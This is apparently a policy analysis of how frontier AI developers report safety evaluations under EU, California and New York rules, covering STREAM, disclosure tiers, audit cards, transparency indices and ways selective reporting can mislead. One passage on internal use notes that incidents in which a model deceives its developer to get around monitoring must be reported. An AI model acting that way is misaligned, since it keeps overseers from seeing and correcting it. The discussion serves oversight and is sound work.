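The second developer would have more trouble with the EU's list, because it would have to describe the scoring and elicitation and hand over its five random samples. If OpenAI adjusted this score by counting every refusal as correct, the two percentages mean that the model answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. The chance that five questions drawn at random from the 60 include no refusals is

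(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.20

So even if the developer did not report the refusals, the AI Office would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing at least one. An official who saw one could ask for a larger sample.

Two reports that follow the Code could still be hard to compare. Suppose two developers each test a model that has a 30% chance of completing each hacking task on a single try, and that tries are independent. If the first developer allows one try per task, it will report a score of about 30%. If the second allows ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works, it will report about 97%, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. If both describe their methods honestly, the AI Office can understand each report, but it can't rank the two models by their scores unless it asks one developer for figures based on the other's method.

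### Models that only the company uses

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help with research. California and New York don't require a transparency report until the developer makes the model available to a third party, and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. To cover this period, both states require large developers to submit, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

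In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. In New York, they send them to DIGIT, which has to agree to any other schedule. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to a guide in the National Law Review.

Neither statute lists what the summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to name the models, or state how many employees use them, what systems the models can reach or which tests it ran. The duty also covers only "any assessment" that exists. A developer that made no assessment that quarter could file nothing, and officials couldn't tell it apart from one that made an assessment and withheld it. The framework partly closes this gap, because a large developer must describe in it how it assesses the risks of internal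 use, and must then follow that description. A missing summary is a clear warning sign if the developer committed to quarterly assessments, but officials learn very little from it if the developer committed only to assessments "as appropriate".

The public won't see these summaries, which are exempt from both states' public-records laws. New York's statute lets DIGIT pass them on to other government bodies. California's has a similar provision for incident and whistleblower reports, but it doesn't mention the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely. That would let an official compare what a company told two states about the same model.

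Incident reports provide a partial check on the summaries. A developer must report an episode in which a model deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty applies even if the company hasn't released the model and nobody was hurt. However, New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a developer that trained and used a model entirely in California could argue that it has no duties under that law until release.

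It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models. The argument that it doesn't starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

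The case in favour relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale. Providers must also notify the European Commission soon after they learn that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen well before release. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories recognise that they should assess risks continuously during development, and they define "use" to include the signatory's own use.

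Whether the recital's exception applies depends largely on what counts as essential to a product. A model that only sorts a company's internal email probably isn't essential, but one that generates the training data for the company's next chatbot, or writes most of its code, arguably is, in which case the exception wouldn't cover it.

Even if the broader reading is correct, it changes little about reporting under the Code, because the Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for AI research until June and releases it in July. California should receive one or two summaries in the meantime, if the developer made any assessments. The AI Office would get its report in July, when the developer would have to describe how it had used the model, including any part the model played in developing or testing other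 models.

If the developer never released the model, that report would never be due, and the AI Office would have to rely on forecasts in other documents. In its safety framework, a signatory estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. In the Model Report for a model already on the market, it describes how it plans to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced versions may differ. Officials can learn from these forecasts that a more dangerous model is coming, but the forecasts don't include test results for a model the company is already using.

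## Standards for reporting a single evaluation

The EU, California and New York let developers decide how to write up each test, so researchers have proposed checklists. One of these, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, lists 28 things a reader needs to know about a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities, and comes with a three-page template for developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

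### What STREAM asks for

The list first requires a developer to state who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might try to make and which ability the test measures. The developer must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks this ability, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. Without this information, a reader can't tell what a score of 60% means. If the test is much easier than real laboratory work, failing it is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it.

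The developer should also publish one question with a sample answer, redacting anything dangerous. Reed and colleagues give the example of a private test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the test's 33 questions as covering biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers couldn't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan the work, and a sample question would have helped.

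Nine criteria cover how the test is built and marked. No test has to meet all nine, because three apply only to human markers and three only to AI markers. These details can change how a result looks. OpenAI gave its o3 model and the older o1 a virology test with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers could not tell that the easier format might be hiding an improvement. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

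AI markers can introduce errors, such as favouring answers from models in their own family. The developer therefore has to name the marking model and state whether it checked the model's marks against those of human experts.

A low score can come from a weak model or from a weak attempt to test it. To help readers tell which, the developer reports which version it tested, which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to get around them, and what prompts and tools they used. For full credit, it must also give details such as the limits on computing time and the data used for any fine-tuning, not just state that the team did "custom fine-tuning".

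STREAM requires developers to report performance with a summary score, a margin of error and the number of runs. Common ways of reporting benchmarks can get the uncertainty wrong, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. The developer must also disclose whether it ran the test under other conditions and what happened. For full credit, it has to say whether the report includes the most worrying score it got under any of them. A developer that tried three versions of a test and published only the safest-looking result would have to leave that question blank, answer "no" or lie.

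A score also needs a comparison, most usefully with human experts, which Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. STREAM requires developers to report the experts' scores, number and qualifications, and the time and resources they had. Experts who are rushed or poorly paid may do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with earlier models, because each new model may look only slightly better than the last even as abilities reach an alarming level.

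The last five criteria cover how a developer gets from scores to a conclusion, and a developer can meet them once for the whole report. It must state its conclusion, what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, and whether it recorded that in advance. If it doesn't say what evidence would have raised the rating, readers can't tell whether any would have. The developer must also predict how much more users might get out of the model over the next three to six months, state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and disclose any notable disagreements.

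### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit. For the conditions of a human baseline, the developer must at least report the time allowed and the resources available to participants. For full credit, it must also describe how it motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

A report gets 1 point for a criterion if it contains all of the minimum information and all or most of the rest. It gets half a point for the minimum alone, and 0 for anything less. Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum, so a report that describes the bonus scheme for experts at length but omits the time limit gets 0. The information also has to be in the model report, so an expert score that appears only in the original benchmark paper doesn't count.

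McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

These points measure the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer that wrote its own answer key can get full credit for that criterion by giving the writers' qualifications and disclosing that nobody checked the key, while a developer with an excellent answer key but a vague description of it would score lower. McCaslin and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

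Some requirements are conditional. For example, a developer must disclose any feature of its recruitment that probably biased the sample of experts. If it discloses nothing, a grader usually can't tell whether there was anything to disclose. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such an omission may not affect the score.

### The same test, reported twice

Suppose a developer has tested an invented model called Heron and puts this paragraph in its model report:

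> We assessed Heron on an in-house test of laboratory troubleshooting, written with biology experts. After extensive work on prompts, Heron scored 40%, below our 50% level of concern. We conclude that Heron would not meaningfully help a novice to make a known biological weapon, and we are releasing it with our standard safeguards.

If the test had written answers and no human baseline, 22 of the 28 criteria would apply. A strict grader might award about 2 points. The summary score is clear and would earn a full point. The threat and the conclusion meet the minimum and would earn half a point each. The other 19 criteria would earn nothing.

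Now suppose the developer fills in the template instead. The table compares the paragraph with a shortened version of the full entry.

| | Vague paragraph | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice and a known biological weapon | A science graduate working alone to grow a known virus; experts think failed experiments stop most such people |
| Meaning of the score | Concern at 50% | A score below 50% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability; the developer chose 50% after the first run |
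| Questions and marking | Not given | 80 questions, picked at random from 200; short written answers; an AI marker that agreed with experts on 90% of a sample |
| Elicitation | "Extensive work on prompts" | Two weeks of work on prompts; one attempt per question; no web search, although the public version has it; no refusals |
| Performance | 40% | 32 of 80 correct in one run, or 40% (95% confidence interval 29–51%) |
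| Other conditions | Not given | With web search, 48 of 80 correct, or 60% (49–71%), the highest score in any run |
| Human baseline | Not given | 12 virologists with PhDs averaged 46% on the same questions, with web search and ten minutes per question |
| Interpretation | Heron would not meaningfully help a novice | Same conclusion; staff had three days to consider the results, and two of the eight disagreed |

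Everything in the vague paragraph could be true, but the full entry undermines its conclusion. The experts had web search and Heron's users will too, so the fairest comparison is between the model's score with web search, 60%, and the experts' 46%. That 60% is also above the developer's level of concern, which is 50%. Even without web search, the model's confidence interval reaches 51%, so the test hasn't clearly shown that Heron is below that level. The developer also chose 50% only after seeing the model's results.

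An official who had only the vague paragraph couldn't know any of this. With the checklist, they would see 19 criteria with no adequate answer and could turn them into questions for the developer. The scoring gives every criterion the same weight, so they couldn't use it to decide which questions mattered most. In this case, knowing the highest score would matter much more than knowing the marker's name. An official with time for only two questions should probably ask for the highest score under any conditions and for the human baseline.

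### Tests that STREAM doesn't cover

McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise STREAM and thought extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Version 1 was still the latest when Reed and colleagues used STREAM in October 2025.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an analysis of how academic studies represent the abilities of AI models, proposes a newer checklist called VERSIO-AI. It applies to a wider range of subjects but covers less of each evaluation, concentrating on elicitation. Researchers can add it to existing reporting standards, such as those for clinical trials of AI, or use it alone for capability tests that no other standard covers. In May 2026, version 1.2 was open for a 60-day public comment period.

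STREAM also isn't sufficient for studies of human users, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. These studies can be closer to real misuse than a set of questions, but they can go wrong in ways that a benchmark can't. For example, participants in the group without AI might read AI-written answers in their search results or use a chatbot at home. Either would make the model look less helpful than it is.

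An appendix to STREAM gives provisional advice on reporting such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix recommends that developers disclose how much AI training the participants had, which models they used, whether safeguards were active, and how the organisers checked that people followed the rules. It has no scored criteria, so a grader can't use it to mark a study as they would a benchmark.

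### Details that are too dangerous to publish

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, proposed a way of deciding who should see the sensitive details of a biological test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers:

- Tier 1 is public. It includes the research question, a general description of the method, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should report results on public benchmarks in full.
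- Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. It includes full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the main elicitation techniques.
- Tier 3 is private. It includes specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. The developer can share these with government agencies "when appropriate".

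STREAM requires developers to describe elicitation publicly in considerable detail, unless a particular detail is sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum instead puts elicitation in Tier 2, although it notes that many experts would prefer to make it public. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish general information, such as how many hours they spent on elicitation. A reader would then learn that Heron's developer had worked on its prompts for two weeks, but not that it had tested the model without web search.

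If a detail is moved out of Tier 1, whether a regulator still sees it depends on what the regulator receives separately. The EU AI Office gets the Model Report with almost no redactions, so it should still see the detail. Officials in California and New York mostly rely on the same transparency report as the public, so they would not see the detail unless the developer sent it to them another way. If the detail is in Tier 3, they might not know there was a weakness to ask about.

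When only a regulator can see the detail, it loses the help of outside readers. Reed and colleagues could put Gemini's scores in context only because other researchers had published how human experts did on the same tests. If those scores had been confidential, the AI Office's staff would have had to notice the problem themselves.

The right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that researchers might publish only general information, such as the overall risk level. This is sensible if the details are dangerous, but the public may then learn least about the tests of the most dangerous models. Some experts in the Forum's discussions wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* an ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim.

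A developer that had simply run a poor test could also claim that its method was too dangerous to publish.

### Attestations from a third party

STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the model report confirms this and includes an attestation from that party. For example, if Heron's developer had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it in the test, it could withhold the technique and have an institute state that it had reviewed the technique and thought the test was thorough.

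This makes it harder for a developer to use danger as an excuse for withholding detail, because it gets the points only if it shares the detail with someone. But STREAM's template has no fields for the attestation itself. An institute might write that it had received a document, that it had read the document and found the method adequate, or that it had repeated the test and got the same score. These assurances are very different, and a regulator should want to know which one it is getting.

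Who gives the assurance also matters. SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and has published reports on such assessments independently of the developers. It follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its own principles on independence and transparency. But the field is small, and SecureBio also designed the virology test that OpenAI used on o3. Two of its staff helped write STREAM.

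Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format that would help readers judge the reviewer. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
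- whether anyone independent reviewed their work, and how to send in corrections.

Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues based the list on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing experts. A developer could include it in a system card next to the attestation instead of publishing it separately. The fifth subject looks especially useful for attestations, and the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined covered it least.

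Audit cards have a limit similar to STREAM's. An auditor can get full marks for reporting on review by explaining that nobody reviewed the work. An official could at least learn from the card that the developer picked and paid the firm that wrote the attestation, gave it two days, and did not let it test the model without safeguards.

These reporting standards still depend on people telling the truth. Developers could in theory attach cryptographic proof that a particular test had run on a particular model and produced a particular score. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses the readiness of technical tools for AI governance, found that no vendor offers this. Available evaluation services can produce clear reports, but readers still have to trust whoever ran the test.

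### Official guidance and international standards

Governments have started to write guidance on running these tests, but it is less specific about what to report. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three sections is about analysing and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

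In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators. The network brings together government AI bodies from ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. The guide covers choosing a test, running it and fixing errors, but has no section on reporting and excludes the interpretation of results, studies of human users and tests of safeguards. It still linked to the draft version of NIST's guide.

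The network's advice on elicitation would still be useful to anyone designing a form. Evaluators should score every model the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do. If they keep adjusting a test, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. An official with that record could see when Heron's developer turned on web search and what difference it made.

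Other international formats cover organisations more than individual tests. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for companies that follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that answered it that year. Its fixed questions are mostly about how a company identifies and manages risks, so a company can answer them without giving any test scores. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can get a certificate for meeting them, but the standard doesn't set a format for reporting test results.

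| Format | Status | Intended users | Fixed fields for a test result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM version 1 | Voluntary | Developers and outside reviewers | Yes, for chemical and biological benchmarks |
| VERSIO-AI 1.2 | Voluntary; candidate version in May 2026 | Researchers who test AI capabilities | A checklist, mainly for elicitation |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Voluntary | Developers running biological tests | No, only categories of information |
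| Audit Cards | Voluntary research proposal | Auditors and developers | Yes, mainly for the context of the test |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; draft in January 2026 | Technical staff who run benchmarks | Recommended practices, including on reporting |
| International Network guide | Voluntary | Third-party evaluators | No |
| OECD questionnaire | Voluntary | Companies following the Hiroshima code | No, its questions are about the organisation |
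| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | No |

European standards could eventually carry more legal weight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards to support the AI Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The Act also allows for such standards for general-purpose models, and lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until one exists. If CEN and CENELEC wrote one with fields like STREAM's, developers would have a strong legal reason to fill them in.

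## What checklists found missing in published reports

Two months after STREAM came out, three of its authors (Reed and colleagues) used it to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were published between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so a low score shows what a developer left out when it had no checklist to follow, not that it refused to fill in a field.

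### Three reports scored against STREAM

Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, giving a reason for every judgement, before the group agreed on a result. Because time was short, only one researcher scored the Gemini report before the group discussion.

To find out what the industry could already report, Reed and colleagues looked for the best example of each of the 23 criteria across the three reports. They found examples that fully met eight criteria and partly met another eight, but none that even partly met the other seven.

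STREAM has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues count 23 without explaining why. This is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply to tests marked by humans and three to tests marked by an AI. Another three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. If only one set from each pair applies to a given test, the most criteria it can be scored on is 23.

Developers did much worse on any single test than on the combined measure, and OpenAI's results varied within one report.

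| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on a test with long answers about biological risks |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying each other. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its score but no human expert scores, while the other two gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to tell whether a model is better than the experts or scored higher by chance. Some other missing details, such as the number of questions, were in the paper that introduced the test.

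Omissions under the seven criteria that nobody met are harder to fix. The missing details include a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reader who doubts a reassuring result needs these details. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers either hadn't thought of them or had a practical reason to withhold them, such as security or commercial value. If a reporting form had listed them, developers could not have left them out by oversight.

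These findings come from a small and favourable sample. Reed and colleagues picked companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and reports detailed enough to compare, which left out the developers with the weakest reports or none. They looked at only one kind of risk. They also scored only benchmarks, so they excluded Anthropic's trial of how much its model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. They expect reasonable people using the same scoring guide to disagree with some of their judgements.

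### What the virology score hid

OpenAI used the easier version of SecureBio's virology test, on which o3 and o1 tied at 59%. On the recommended version, which asks for every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Someone who read only OpenAI's report in April 2025 might have seen no reason to ask for stronger safeguards, even though the test measures troubleshooting, the skill OpenAI's staff suspect novices lack.

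Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the practical ceiling of the easier version. This can happen well below 100% if, for example, some of the questions are ambiguous. Once two models are at the ceiling, their scores can't show which is better.

The harder version doesn't give the true size of the improvement either. If a model must judge four statements correctly to get a question right, one that is right about 77% of single statements will get about 35% of the questions (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35), and one that is right about 81.5% of them will get about 44% (0.815⁴ ≈ 0.44). In this made-up example, a gap of less than five points in the underlying skill produces a nine-point gap in the scores. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

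The STREAM checklist might not have caught the problem, because it asks developers to report where they depart from a test's standard method, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. A grader could still have seen that each question had only one correct option and asked whether a harder version would give a different result. It took a second round of testing to find out.

OpenAI did better with another test in the same report, which covered laboratory protocols. It clearly explained that it had changed the test from multiple choice to written answers and why that mattered.

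### Scoring companies from year to year

Other researchers have scored whole companies, which lets readers follow changes over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

These totals are a poor measure of how much companies disclose about safety tests, because the index also covers topics as varied as water use and the terms for users. Its risk category has only five indicators, which together account for 5 of the 100 possible points.

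Companies tended to disclose that they had tested for risks, but often not in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a model has seen the questions during training, its score may reflect memory more than ability.

The average score had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also included xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and their low scores pulled the average down.

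Those changes don't fully explain the lower scores. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. If the harder indicators had affected every company equally, the losses would have been more similar. Part of the difference may come from who prepared the reports. In 2024 the companies submitted their own, but in 2025 the researchers gathered the information for six of them, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

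Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six categories, one of which is information sharing. In that category, one company got a B+, two got a B−, and six got between D+ and D−. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts reviewed public material, including model cards, up to 3 June. They graded each company as a whole, so an official couldn't tell from a D which report lacked which detail.

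### Searching for gaps by computer

Researchers can check far more reports with software, but the lack of a common format makes this difficult. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 other model cards and found 947 different section names. Developers had put information on how to use a model under 97 different headings, so a reader can't easily confirm that a document leaves this information out.

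*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts results from many public sources into one format. By June 2026 it held almost 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The tool flags a result if the public record is missing any of the basic settings needed to run the test again. For a simple test, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the results checked.

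For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the tool had results from both the developer and outsiders. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

A blank in this tool doesn't prove that the developer kept something secret. Reuel and colleagues collected results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a setting could have been lost during collection.

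Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information they looked for, or about 3 of 28 fields. This figure probably reflects how much of the database they had filled in more than how much the benchmarks' creators had disclosed. The database had automatically generated descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and those without one scored 11%. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no description, the median was almost bound to be very low.

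The comparison of scores from different sources is more informative for a regulator. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark combinations had results from more than one organisation. Of the 181 sets of scores that could be compared across organisations, 94 had differences above the tool's 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it. A developer could enter either figure in a fully completed form, and an official who saw only that form would have no reason to question it.

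### Mistaking a complete report for a good test

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may use a high completeness score as evidence that their testing was good. They call this "safetywashing". Their tool, like STREAM, measures documentation rather than rigour, so they do not give grades or set a pass mark. They admit that people may still misread the scores.

The scores for xAI show the risk. Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues put it at about 80%, among the best in their study. Mamirov and colleagues based 45% of the score on safety topics and had three AI models vote on whether the public information on each topic was detailed, superficial or absent. Wan and colleagues gave most of their points for other subjects, such as training data and how people use the model. Neither score shows whether xAI's tests were any good, and an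 official who saw only one could conclude that xAI was either unusually open or unusually secretive.

A safety section may also contain very little information about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety information, as identified by a keyword search. Much of that information consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested the model. Frontier laws do not cover most of these models, but a frontier developer could use the same warning to fill in a field on a form.

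Even a detailed entry may be wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that California and New York ask for summaries without giving officials a technical way to check them, so officials have to rely on the company's description. Checking a description usually requires access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives a recent example in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models for a report on risk.

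### Late and missing reports

A checklist for reports can't reveal that a whole report is missing. To notice that, someone has to start from a list of models and look for a report on each.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed what seven companies had reported about safety tests of their leading models. Its entry for chemical and biological tests of DeepSeek's R1 model is "None". For Claude Opus 4, it lists more than ten evaluations and a high level of detail. A study like that of Reed and colleagues would not have shown this difference, because they compared only existing reports that had enough detail.

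The institute chose one leading model per company, a method that could easily miss a variant such as GPT-5.4 Pro. A regulator would need a list of every version on sale.

A reporting form would also need the model's release date and the report's publication date, so that an official could see any delay at once. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report that Reed and colleagues scored came out at least eight weeks after Fortune noticed that there was none, although Google may have published an earlier version in between. STREAM scores don't account for such delays, so a developer would get the same score for publishing on the day of the model's release as for publishing months later.

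### Whether developers filled the gaps

The best evidence that scoring companies can lead them to disclose more comes from the early years of the Transparency Index. The researchers scored companies on the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In the second year, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every previously scored company published something new.

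This seems to have worked partly because the researchers asked for particular items and spent months discussing the answers with the companies. Most of the new information was about computing power, rules for users and the workers who prepare training data, so the results are weaker evidence about safety tests. The progress didn't always last. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

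The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risks than in the previous edition. Its reviewers still thought that companies paid too little attention to important risks and used outside reviewers who weren't truly independent.

OpenAI has filled part of a gap that Reed and colleagues identified. They noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and suggested that it share them more publicly, which it did for its laboratory tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The checklist may not have caused the change, since OpenAI was also under pressure from new laws and other critics to disclose more.

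When SecureBio tested another OpenAI model in 2026, it also published a detail that STREAM asks for. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous biology questions during the tests. An official who checked only OpenAI's own documents might not find this detail.

Customers don't seem to be putting much pressure on developers to fill the remaining gaps. Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information its model card contained. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier model developers still rarely reported results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy.

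### Whether officials would catch more

Researchers found all of these gaps, and they chose what to look for and could spend weeks on it. Officials may have less time and technical knowledge, and a uniform format might help them either more or less than it helps specialists.

Reuel and colleagues came closest to studying whether standardised reporting exposes omissions to regulators. They interviewed 12 people about their tool, including four who worked in government, two of whom ran evaluations at an agency that isn't a regulator. The policy staff wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore has a summary view that turns a blank field into a sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

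The feedback was mostly positive. One of the government evaluators preferred the tool to other ways of reviewing results, and the head of policy at a non-profit said it saved a huge amount of time. But Reuel and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts. They also asked only whether the tool was useful, and did not ask how many omissions people found with it.

A direct test of whether a standard format exposes omissions would be fairly simple. Researchers could remove important details from some model reports, give officials half of the reports in a standard format and half in the developers' own layouts, and count how many omissions the officials found and how long it took. Some reports should have every field filled in but describe a badly designed evaluation. If officials approved more of these in the standard format than in the developers' layouts, the format would be making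 them less careful about the omissions that matter most.

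## Tests that were never run or never reported

A developer can truthfully fill in every field of a safety form and still give an official the wrong impression. The form contains only what the developer enters, so an official can find out what is missing only by comparing it with another record.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model used earlier to illustrate STREAM, submits a complete form with reassuring results. The form could mislead in any of these ways:

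| What happened | What the official sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran an important test | Complete entries for the tests it did run | A list of planned tests, filed in advance |
| It ran a test and left out the result | Complete entries for the other tests | The advance list with run logs, or a whistleblower |
| It ran a test several times and reported the most reassuring run | One score and a description of the method | Run logs that cover every attempt |
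| The test understated what Heron can do, or would do | A low score, honestly reported | Independent results, and tests closer to real use |

### Planned tests and run logs

A form can include a question about whether the developer ran a particular test, so that a developer with bad results can no longer pass for one that never ran it, as it can in Dye's model. But the form covers only the tests that its writers thought of. With an advance list, the developer names the tests itself, before it knows the results. If Heron's developer lists a study of human users in March and reports in June without one, an official can spot the omission without knowing any biology.

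The closest existing document to an advance list of tests is the safety framework, but a developer can promise there to assess biological risk without naming a single test. A developer could also leave a test off an advance list because it expected a bad result, though an official reading the list would at least have a chance to object before the model's release.

An advance list of tests doesn't show whether the developer ran them. To find out, the official needs run logs, the records that testing software makes of each run, including the model version, settings, time and score. CSIS recommends that US agencies require audit logs when they buy frontier AI systems. A regulator could similarly ask for safety test logs and check them for results missing from the report.

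Logs are only useful if they are complete, and staff could run an awkward test on a system that doesn't keep logs. An employee who knows about the test may then be the only source of information about it. Employees can also explain things that logs don't record, such as why a manager cancelled a test. But a regulator can't rely on employees being willing to risk their jobs to come forward.

### The most reassuring of several runs

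A model's score varies from run to run. Suppose Heron would average 54% over many runs of a test, above the 50% at which its developer becomes concerned, and that its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points. A single run then has about a 16% chance of coming in below 50%. The chance that at least one of five runs does so is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

A developer that runs the test five times and reports the lowest score therefore has a better-than-even chance of showing that Heron is below its level of concern. The reported score would be genuine, and everything on the form about how the developer got it would be true.

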